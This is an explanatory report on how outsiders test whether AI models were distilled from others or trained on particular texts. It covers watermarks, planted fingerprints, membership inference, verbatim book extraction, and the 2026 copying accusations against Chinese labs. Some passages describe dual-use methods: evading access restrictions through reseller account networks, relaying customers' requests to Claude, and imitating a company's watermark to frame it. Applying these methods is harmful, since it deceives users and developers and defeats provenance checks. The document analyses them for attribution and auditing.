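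A student model also can't inherit a watermark that its teacher did not yet have. Kimi K3's weights came out in July 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their watermarks in August and October. Any accusation based on a watermark, like the US Treasury Secretary's, has to be consistent with such dates.

### Looking for a watermark without the key

Outsiders find it hard to check whether a model is watermarked. A watermark with a fixed key always pushes the model towards the same words after the same preceding tokens. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried to check Claude for a watermark by asking it to complete sentences with one of four fruits, placed directly after a long number. If the watermark was active, a given number should have made the same fruit more likely however the sentence began.

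A published version of this test detected no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Desyatirikov then redesigned the test to use 40-digit numbers that differed only in the last digit. Depending on the number, the share of Fable's answers naming the fruit it named most often varied by 57 percentage points. The figure was 7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which Anthropic listed as watermarked at the time. By November, Anthropic listed both as watermarked. Sonnet's figure had risen to 47 points, and its preferences closely followed Fable's.

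The official result was still inconclusive. Fable had refused 44 per cent of the requests, and some numbers more often than others, which broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance. Haiku 4.5 showed almost no change after Anthropic listed it as watermarked, and an unmarked Qwen model varied by 59 points just because it associated certain digits with certain fruits. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour. The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence for this, since the prompts were the same before and after.

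### False positives with a fixed key

The calculation of one false alarm in 90,000 treats the key as random. A real service draws one key and uses it for every text, and that key may flag human text more often than average. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 90 per cent of keys never flag human text and the other 10 per cent flag a tenth of it. The average false-positive rate is then 1 per cent, but a service with one of the bad keys has a rate of 10 per cent.

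Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks at an advertised false-positive rate of 1 per cent. For textGrain, whose detector they rebuilt from OpenAI's technical report, the average rate stayed near 1 per cent, but some keys went well above it. The SynthID detector that they believe Google uses takes its threshold from a sample of unmarked text, so the threshold is reliable only for similar text. On Python code, the detector exceeded the advertised rate with every key.

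For watermarks with a calculated null distribution, such as green lists, Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold. A company that wants a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can split it into a 0.5 per cent risk of having drawn a bad key and a 0.5 per cent false-positive rate if the key is good. It then flags a text only if the p-value is below 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000. If the average false-positive rate over all keys is that low, no more than 0.5 per cent of keys can have a rate above 0.5 per cent. The company would still flag the passage with 130 green tokens, but not one with 128. The correction does not work for a detector like SynthID's that relies on a sample.

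The z-score adds a smaller error. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that it is imprecise and produces more false positives than expected. Dao and colleagues use the exact binomial probability instead and count each repeated combination of tokens only once.

### Editing and dilution

Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector, with a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 per cent of 400-token ones. The detection rate fell to 17 per cent after a quarter of the words had changed. OpenAI also reported substantially lower rates for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

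Changing one word weakens the watermark so much because it also changes the lists for the words that follow. If each list depends on the two preceding tokens, a token is certain to keep its colour only if it and those two tokens are unchanged. When an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, 0.75³, or 42 per cent, of positions meet this condition. In the example passage, the surplus of 30 green tokens would shrink to about 13, and z would fall from 4.2 to 1.8.

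Mixing marked text with other writing weakens the score in a different way. If someone put the same passage into an unmarked document ten times as long, the surplus would still be 30, but the standard deviation would rise to 22 and z would be only 1.3. TextSeal's detector searches for marked segments instead of scoring the whole document, and its results remained clear at this level of dilution.

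### Radioactivity

A watermark can also leave a trace in a model that trains on marked text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect, which they called radioactivity, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They had a small Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The watermark's green lists covered a quarter of the vocabulary and depended on the two preceding tokens. They then fine-tuned a student, Llama-7B, on datasets with different shares of marked text.

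Running the ordinary detector on the student's answers works poorly because the student learns the bias only for pairs of preceding tokens that occurred in its marked training data, and most of what it writes involves other pairs. If the student's weights are available, the tester can concentrate on the pairs that did occur in that data.

1. The tester feeds text from the watermarked teacher into the student.
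2. At each position, the tester notes which token the student predicts next and whether that token is green.
3. The tester counts each combination of tokens only once. Positions also don't count if the two preceding tokens appeared earlier in the input, because the student could be copying the marked text in front of it.
4. The tester compares the number of green predictions with the quarter expected from a student that never saw marked text.

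A tester can detect a weak bias by scoring enough tokens. If 25.5 per cent of predictions were green instead of 25 per cent, it would take about 136,000 tokens to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁵. The researchers scored up to several million.

When 5 per cent of the student's fine-tuning data was marked, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵. The result was stronger if the tester had saved the answers that the student's developer collected. The p-value was typically about 10⁻⁶ when only 0.1 per cent of the saved answers had gone into the training data, and below 10⁻³⁰ when 10 per cent had. Training on marked text hardly changed the student's average score on four benchmarks, so a developer would be unlikely to notice the watermark from the student's performance.

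The test also works on a student that returns only text, but it is orders of magnitude more powerful when the student's weights are open. In the text-only version, the tester prompts the student to write in the style of the marked data and scores a token only if the two tokens before it form a pair that is common in the teacher's output.

Radioactivity tests avoid the main weakness of distillation tests based on natural resemblance, which can mistake one teacher for another. Learning from a different teacher would not lead a model to follow this teacher's key. The p-value is still an average over keys, as it is for a single text, but a value below 10⁻⁵ would also meet the stricter threshold of 1 in 40,000.

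A positive result would not show intent, as with unmarked distillation tests. As marked text spreads across the web, more models will have trained on some of it unintentionally, and a sensitive enough test would flag them. Saved answers that were sent to a suspicious account would be better evidence, because a test could then focus on text that was never on the web.

### Whether the trace lasts

Sander and colleagues' 2024 result may be too optimistic for the watermarks now in use. They used a green-list bonus of 3, which multiplies a green token's odds by 20. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that students need far more examples to learn watermarks that distort the text less, and SynthID-Text is designed not to distort it. TextSeal, a later watermark, also leaves the probabilities of single tokens undistorted, but its developers report that students still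 inherit a detectable signal, including from reasoning traces.

*Watermark Basins* found that further training weakens the trace a teacher's watermark leaves in a student. In the 2023 experiments, students that had learned to produce watermarked text lost the ability after fine-tuning on normal text. Rewording the teacher's answers before training should also weaken the trace, because it changes the token combinations that carry the signal.

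These experiments are also small. The fine-tuning set in the 2024 study had 14 million tokens, about a millionth of Kimi K2's pretraining data. The experiments show that a trace can pass from teacher to student, but we can't infer from them how often a test would find it in a leading model after months of other training.

### Secret prompts and responses

To help detect stolen weights, a developer can plant a fingerprint in its model by fine-tuning it to give particular replies to secret, unusual prompts. The developer later sends those prompts to a suspect model. If the suspect model gives the planted replies, it was probably built from the marked model's weights. The test needs only text outputs, but it is poorly suited to detecting distillation, since a student model would learn the replies only if its training data happened to include them.

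If the developer picks each planted reply at random from 1,000 possible ones, an unrelated model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching on each prompt, whatever it answers. If matches on different prompts are independent, the chance of matching on at least three of ten prompts is about 1 in 8 million. Testers could not measure a rate that low for a natural fingerprint, because there are too few unrelated models.

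A planted prompt may work only once, because the suspect's operator can record and block it. Developers therefore want to plant many of them. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 prompt-response pairs in one model, enough for more than 2,400 checks with ten fresh prompts each.

Natural fingerprints have the advantage of working on models already in circulation. Hu and colleagues point out that planted fingerprints must be added before release and that adding them can make the model worse.

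### Marks designed to pass to a student

In 2026, independent safety researchers proposed a planted mark meant to survive distillation. They picked neurons in the teacher model that are active neither too often nor too rarely. A secret key linked each neuron to 256 tokens and determined whether each token should become more or less likely when the neuron was active. They then fine-tuned the teacher to behave this way. A student that imitates the teacher should pick up the same small shifts, even though it has different neurons.

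To test a suspect model, the researchers measure how its token probabilities differ between texts that activate the chosen neurons in the teacher and texts that do not. They count how many tokens move in the direction set by the key, and compare that count with the counts for 1,000 random keys.

The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and the students had 1.5 billion. The test flagged only one suspect, the student trained on the marked teacher's full probabilities. A student trained on the teacher's text alone scored 2.3 standard deviations above the random keys (p = 0.012), or 1.8 after a correction for the teacher's natural behaviour (p = 0.035). Neither result met the researchers' threshold. The scheme therefore does not yet work for students trained on text alone, which is the usual case with leading closed models. It also needs token probabilities from the suspect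 model.

Authors and publishers can mark their text by adding passages about an invented entity, a method Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*. A model that trains on the text may memorise the invented details, and anyone can check by asking it questions. Because the passages read like ordinary prose, a developer's filters are less likely to remove them than to remove a string of random characters. Models memorised the details more easily when the passages were longer, more numerous and more varied.

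### Trusting the key holder

An accuser who could choose the key after seeing the suspect model could manufacture evidence. Among 100,000 random keys, about one would give a p-value as low as 10⁻⁵ by chance. An accuser could also collect a suspect's odd replies to strange prompts and then claim to have planted them. To rule this out, a developer could deposit its key or its planted pairs with a neutral party before the alleged copying. The neutral party could then run the test itself, so the court or the public wouldn't have to rely on the accuser's word. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that commits the developer to the key without revealing it.

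A deposit does not prevent others from imitating the mark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* warns that someone could train a model to reproduce a company's watermark, generate harmful text and damage the company's reputation. The detector would attribute the text to the company's model, which did not generate it. Someone who discovered a company's planted prompts and replies could also train them into an unrelated model to make it look stolen, or frame an innocent developer by releasing a dataset of marked answers under a false description.

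## Testing whether a given text was in the training data

Authors who plant a mark in their work before publishing it can later look for that mark in a model. Most texts carry no mark, so a tester has to use membership inference to find out whether a text is a "member", meaning that it was in the model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied membership inference in models that classify records. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where membership alone is sensitive.

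### The basic test

Training on a text makes it more probable to the model, so its loss should be lower than if the model had not trained on it. The tester can measure only the actual loss, which also depends on how predictable the text is. A software licence has a low loss in almost any model, and an unusual poem has a high loss even in a model that trained on it.

Some corrections use only the model under test. One divides the loss by the text's compressed size, since repetitive text compresses well. Another, Min-K%, averages over only the least probable tokens, because an unseen text is more likely to contain a few very improbable words. A more direct correction subtracts the tested model's loss from that of a second model, called the reference. A software licence then scores close to zero, because both models predict it well. Rawat and colleagues' distillation test also uses this correction.

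The ideal reference is the same model trained in the same way but without the text. The strongest attacks approximate it by training many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles more.

The leading closed services do not return the probabilities that these methods need, so most of the evidence comes from open models.

### Average scores and low false-positive rates

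Researchers usually report a test's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Two tests with the same AUC can differ greatly in their value as evidence. Suppose the first gives half the members an unmistakable score and scores the rest at random. Its AUC is 0.75, and it catches about half the members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The second raises every member's score slightly, so the scores of members and non-members form two overlapping bell curves. With the same AUC, it catches only about 8 per cent of members at that false-positive rate. An accuser needs the first kind of test, but AUC alone can't distinguish it from the second.

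### Results on large models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested attacks on members and non-members taken from the training and held-out parts of the same public text collection. Most attacks did little better than chance. A likely reason, according to *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), is that a model is trained on each text only a few times, among a huge number of other texts, many of which overlap with it.

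The attacks might also have been too weak, since nobody had trained reference models at that scale. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and each attack used 128 of them. When the target had been trained once on each text, with 20 training tokens per parameter, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2 per cent. The attack did better when the target had been trained twice on each text, with an AUC of 0.74 instead of 0.62 for one small model.

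Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 attacks on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. They matched texts from the training data with texts outside it on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. Results improved between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters but not between 13 billion and 32 billion, so even larger models may not be easier to test. Collections of maths problems were much easier to detect than other text.

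### Members and non-members that differ

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 on large models, but most had drawn their members and non-members from different periods. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia text written before 2017 and its non-members from text written after 2023. A program could tell many of them apart by looking for recent years and names. In 2024, Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers with no access to the model beat the best reported attacks on several such benchmarks.

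When Shi, Xiang and colleagues deliberately mismatched their two groups to measure the effect, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42. Good results on commercial models, including those of Niu and colleagues, are also hard to interpret because the training data is secret, so a tester can only presume which texts are members.

### A training run with a known counterfactual

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents similar in source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage near the end of OLMo 2 1B's training with these documents included. The original model had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it served as the counterfactual.

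The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and seen at most once. On average, seeing a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2 per cent. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs, so the effect is real, but it was small compared with the differences between documents. With the counterfactual as the reference, the AUC was 0.77, but the test caught only 3.8 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If 1 candidate in 20 were a member, 17 per cent of the flagged documents would be members.

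In practice, testers do not have the exact counterfactual, so Banaei and colleagues also tried references that an outsider might obtain. The last column shows how many pairs of documents a tester needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a model was trained on a whole collection.

| Reference | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of several scores) | 0.57 | not given |
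| Published version from before this stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| Model trained on the same data in another order | 0.75 | 14 |
| Exact counterfactual | 0.77 | 13 |

Someone testing a closed model normally has no reference, as in the first row. Under that condition, no score identified more than 1.6 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The compression score, which did best in *OLMo-Detect*, had an AUC of only 0.52 here. *OLMo-Detect* did not match its texts on difficulty, which may partly explain why the score did better there.

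With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the test detected 52 per cent of short posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. For papers, the detection rate rose with repetition, from 6 per cent after one exposure to 14 per cent after two, 41 per cent after four and 79 per cent after eight. These rates are rough, because each level above one exposure had only about 100 pairs, and the threshold depended on just one or two papers. Repetition makes a much-copied book far easier to test for than an article that appeared on one website.

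Later training weakened the trace but did not remove it. After the institute's full post-training recipe, 89 per cent of the average effect remained, and the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

### The missing counterfactual

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, argue that the main problem, which better attacks would not solve, is that an accuser has to show the test would rarely flag the text if the model had not trained on it. Measuring that rate means retraining the model many times without the text. An outsider does not know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and could not afford the computation.

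Accusers usually measure false positives on other texts, which doesn't show how often models trained without the disputed text would be wrongly flagged for it. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain poem would still give it a low loss by chance, and no model gives a low loss to any of 1,000 other unseen poems. The accuser would find no false positives among the 1,000, but the false-positive rate for this poem would be 50 per cent.

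The comparison texts also have to resemble the disputed one, and those written after the model's data cutoff differ from it in date. An accuser could compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff, but this works only for recent texts, and the developer may have collected that source much earlier. But even with similar texts, the test can fail. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test to a judge, and the accused company discrediting it by showing how often it fails on similar records.

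The argument holds for an outsider testing a closed model, but is weaker when the developer cooperates. Banaei and colleagues could build a counterfactual because the institute had published its training data, the order of the data and the training recipe, and a developer could build one for its own model. But even with a nearly perfect counterfactual, Banaei and colleagues could not detect most individual documents.

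### Randomly chosen strings

An author can avoid the need for a counterfactual by adding something random to a text before publishing it. Zhang, Das and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that puts a random nine-digit number in each article. If the model never saw the number, it has no reason to prefer it to any other. The tester ranks the possible numbers by loss and checks whether the real one is among the lowest *k*. The false-positive rate is then at most

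k / number of possible strings

The tester can compare the real number with 999 others drawn at random instead of ranking all billion. If the real one has the lowest loss, the chance of a false positive is 1 in 1,000. This holds however the developer trained the model, because the publisher chose the number at random. Kuditipudi and colleagues' palimpsestic test uses randomness in a similar way, but relies on the developer having shuffled the training data.

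The string must carry no information that other people would repeat, so a publisher might hide it in the code of a web page. Adding a string cannot help with works already in circulation. The model may also not remember a string it saw only once, and a developer's filters may remove it, so a negative result is only weak evidence that the text was not in the training data, though a positive result is strong evidence that it was.

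### Many texts at once

Publishers usually want to know about a whole archive, which dataset inference can test by combining weak evidence from many texts. Maini and colleagues proposed the method in 2021 and applied it to language models in 2024. The evidence can add up quickly. In an experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the average difference between the inserted document and its partner was 0.71 times the standard deviation of those differences. With 13 pairs, the expected average is 0.71 × √13, or about 2.6 standard errors above zero. A test at the 5 per cent level requires 1.64, so it succeeds about 80 per cent of the time.

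Adding documents does not correct a bad comparison. Most of the inserted text was scientific papers, and training on it also made other papers more probable. Papers that were never in the training data gained 0.042 in average log-probability per token, more than the extra 0.023 a paper gained from being included itself. In a comparison of 13 of these unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials.

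Maini and colleagues suggested that authors could use unpublished drafts as the comparison, but Zhang, Das and colleagues object that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the novels, would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text with Leo Osborne as the hero. The test would flag the model's developer even if it had carefully removed the books. Dataset inference is therefore most convincing for obscure texts that nobody quotes, if the author also has comparable unpublished texts.

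### Verbatim recall

A model that recites a long passage provides evidence of another kind. Zhang, Das and colleagues approximate the false-positive rate as

prompts tried / plausible continuations

Researchers commonly require a model to reproduce at least 50 tokens of a passage, or about 37 words, and the prompt must not contain the passage. A match that long is unlikely to be luck. If each of the 50 tokens could be either of two equally likely words, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible continuations, and a tester who tried 100 prompts would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of getting the right one by luck. This figure is only illustrative, because real continuations are not equally likely.

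*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection. It counted a 50-token passage as memorised if the model, given the 50 tokens before it, would produce it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely. It reproduced nearly all of the Harry Potter novel from the first few words.

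Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, got similar results from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave the models only the opening of each book and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) |
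|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a fair ranking. Most runs on other copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' data cutoffs, and extracted nothing.

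Recall on this scale shows that the words reached the model during training, but not which copy they came from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the training data and retrained the model. It still completed about 40 per cent of them. After stricter filtering that also removed partial matches, it completed about 1 per cent. Near-duplicates and predictable patterns, such as counting, explained the remaining completions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B and found that many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate.

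These sequences are much shorter than the passages from novels, and a model could not have produced 6,000 words of Harry Potter by chance or by counting. It could, though, have learned a single famous page from a website that quoted it. A model can also be deliberately trained to complete passages that never appeared whole in its training data, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed using training sets built from altered fragments.

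### When a model recites nothing

A model's failure to recite a text is very weak evidence that the text was absent from its training data. Several language models are known to have been trained on Books3, yet most of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested had not memorised most of its books. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted and how well membership inference worked on it, so extraction and membership inference can miss different texts.

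Post-training can also hide memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for passages from 81 books, and none of its answers matched a book for more than 26 consecutive words. After further training on other books, the models in the study produced matches of more than 460 words.

The same paper's headline figure, that models can reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book, is much weaker. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that it counts matches as short as five words, which often occur by chance, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries that could give away the wording. When the researchers trained on one author and tested on others, matches covered 49 per cent of a book on average, but only 5.6 per cent of that coverage, or less than 3 per cent of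 the average book, came from passages of at least 50 words. The objection does not apply to the longest matches, and Cooper accepts that further training can reveal text a chat model would not otherwise recite.

### Questions used in distillation

Membership inference can also show which questions a developer used to distil a reasoning model. A tester who has the question but not the teacher's answer cannot measure the loss on the full training example. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the student model's own answer. If the student trained on the question, it tends to generate almost every token with a probability near 1; otherwise, more of the probabilities are lower. The score measures how far the probabilities of the first 300 generated tokens fall below 1.

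The best result was an AUC of 0.918, for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained on the S1 dataset. The test caught 47 per cent of the training questions at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, so a flag would multiply the odds that the developer used a question by 47. On two other datasets, the AUC was between 0.56 and 0.73 for models of three sizes. The researchers trained the student models on small sets of questions and tested them straight afterwards, whereas a commercial model may go through much more training.

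This method could show that a developer had trained on a public benchmark's questions, which would inflate the model's score. It does not identify the teacher, and it requires the probabilities of the generated tokens, which GPT-6 models do not provide when they reason.

### Data cutoffs and the mix of sources

A tester can estimate a model's data cutoff by asking about events from successive months and noting when its answers start to fail. This estimate tends to be too early because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data includes less about the final months before the cutoff. A model may also have several cutoffs. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that a developer may have collected one source long before another, and that OpenAI acknowledges using some data from after its official cutoff. If a model without a search tool correctly describes an unpredictable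 event, some of its training data must be newer than the event.

Recalled text can also hint at its source. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues searched two web collections, totalling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the book passages their models had produced. About 90 per cent of the passages longer than 150 words were in neither collection, while 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, another pirated library. This suggests that the developers trained on complete books. It doesn't show where they got them, since they could also have bought and scanned the same titles.

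The proportions of the mix are harder to infer. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, scientific papers made up by far the largest share of the new text, and unseen papers also showed the largest gains. Among the smaller sources, however, the gains did not follow the amount of text added. A tester might notice that a model had trained heavily on scientific papers, but could not tell from this how many tokens of them it had seen.

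### The size of the training set

A compute estimate needs the total number of training tokens, and none of these methods measures it. The closest approach is to test a sample from a known collection and correct the result for errors:

share in training = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If a test had the true-positive rate of 3.8 per cent and false-positive rate of 1 per cent that Banaei and colleagues reported, and it flagged 2 per cent of a sample, that would imply that 36 per cent of the sampled texts were in the training data. If the real false-positive rate were 1.5 per cent, the estimate would fall to 22 per cent. Even an exact figure would cover only the collection sampled. A developer may also have used private or synthetic text that no outsider can sample, and the compute formula counts a text again each time the model trains on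 it.

Hayes and colleagues found no simple relationship between the strength of the membership signal and the size of the training set, so a faint signal does not necessarily indicate a very large training set. They used 20 training tokens per parameter, so larger models had larger training sets, but the AUC was 0.70 at 85 million parameters, 0.55 at 489 million and 0.65 at 604 million.

Verbatim recall gives a true lower bound on the size of a model's training data, but a very low one. Books3 contains nearly 200,000 books. If each has about 130,000 tokens, proving that a model had trained on all of them would establish only about 26 billion tokens of training data, less than 0.2 per cent of Kimi K2's pretraining data.

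## What public accusations of copying have rested on

In 2026, American AI developers and the US government publicly accused several Chinese companies of training their models on answers from American models. The accusations hardly relied on tests of the accused models' outputs. Most of the published evidence describes how the accused companies used the American services, namely which accounts sent requests, where the requests came from and what they asked for.

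### Anthropic's first accusation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the companies got access through resellers, which run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans.

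| Company | Exchanges | What linked the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product roadmap |

Anthropic also cites matching IP addresses and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.

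These indicators are evidence of who sent the requests, and the repetitive prompts suggest that the purpose was to collect training data. None of the indicators comes from the accused companies' models, so they are weaker evidence of what happened to the answers afterwards. The evidence is strongest in the MiniMax case, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

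Account records can also reveal copying that output tests would probably miss. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and those grades could serve as scores for reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns from Claude's judgements without imitating its sentences, so a test for Claude's style might not detect the copying.

Anthropic claims "high confidence" in all three attributions but gives no error rate, and outsiders cannot inspect the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusation to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

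OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. Rawat and colleagues' test had ranked OpenAI's o1 near the top as a possible teacher of DeepSeek-R1, but the test used a poor reference model. Each kind of evidence is consistent with DeepSeek having trained on OpenAI's outputs, though neither would be enough to prove it alone.

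### Alibaba and the forwarded requests

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest, which had over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the total in the February accusation. They used a fixed prompt to make Claude write out its reasoning before each answer. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

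That claim covers training as well as collection, and Anthropic does not explain how it knows. It may have learned some of this from the requests themselves. Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, and SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Code like this would be much better evidence of training than a large number of questions.

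The report also shows that account records can mislead. Some accounts in one of Alibaba's two pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same resellers. Attributing every request from a shared network to one company would therefore blame it for some requests that other companies made. SenseTime also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so its own account records would not have shown how much of Claude's text it had.

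Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's, relaying almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, so a single account could easily have passed for an ordinary customer's. Anthropic also says that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

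If this is right, answers that resemble Claude's when Kimi is tested through Moonshot's own service might have come from Claude, and so would not be evidence that Kimi had learned from Claude. A tester can avoid this problem by running Kimi's published weights on a trusted machine.

Comparing the service with those weights could expose the forwarding itself, but only if the tester sent the kind of request that was being forwarded. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also forwarded requests, choosing those that showed signs of coming from an outside coding tool such as Claude Code. Ordinary test questions sent directly to DeepSeek would have got answers from DeepSeek's own model.

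### The accusation against Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. Chiacu reported for Reuters that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Lawfare quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models.

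Chiacu's report mentions no logs, model outputs or test results, though the word "information" suggests intelligence or evidence from a company. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts objected to the lack of justification and called the accusations "political" and "reckless". They also argued that distillation is not intellectual property theft, because a model's output is not under copyright. This legal objection would apply even if Moonshot had used Fable.

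### The 15-day reply

Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. The best-known reply came from an employee, Randy Xian. He wrote sarcastically on X that Moonshot must have trained a leading model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July.

The reply's count wrongly starts on 1 July, the date Fable returned, which Kahn (2026) covered the next day in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*. The model must already have been available by 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to take it down, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes. Moonshot could therefore have begun collecting Fable's answers at least 34 days before K3's release.

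Even 15 days could be enough for a final round of fine-tuning. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could collect 3.75 million exchanges in 15 days. If each contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 7.5 billion tokens. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so one pass through this text would take

6 × 104 billion × 7.5 billion = 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

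A thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, could do this in a little over three hours. Cleaning the answers and testing the model would take longer, and so would reinforcement learning. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which suggests that a company with a working system for collecting answers can redirect it quickly.

Xian's point is much stronger against the idea that most of K3's ability came from Fable. Pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes far longer than 15 days of fine-tuning, and Moonshot must have done most of the pretraining before it could have collected many of Fable's answers. Based on the dates, Fable could have improved K3 late in training, but the dates can't show that it did.

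### The watermark claim

The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also cited the discovery of watermarks. This is the only part of the accusation that may rest on K3's own outputs. A watermark inherited from a teacher model could be excellent evidence, but the claim means little unless readers know whose watermark it was, which texts or model contained it, and how likely a match was by chance.

Of the three American developers with a confirmed text watermark, only Google had announced its watermark before K3's release. Finding Google's watermark in K3 would be evidence that Moonshot had learned from Gemini, not Fable. Anthropic might have been watermarking text before it said so, but an accuser would then have to show that Fable's answers carried the watermark when Moonshot collected them. Bessent might also have been using "watermark" loosely, for instance to describe a model calling itself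 Claude, which is very weak evidence of distillation.

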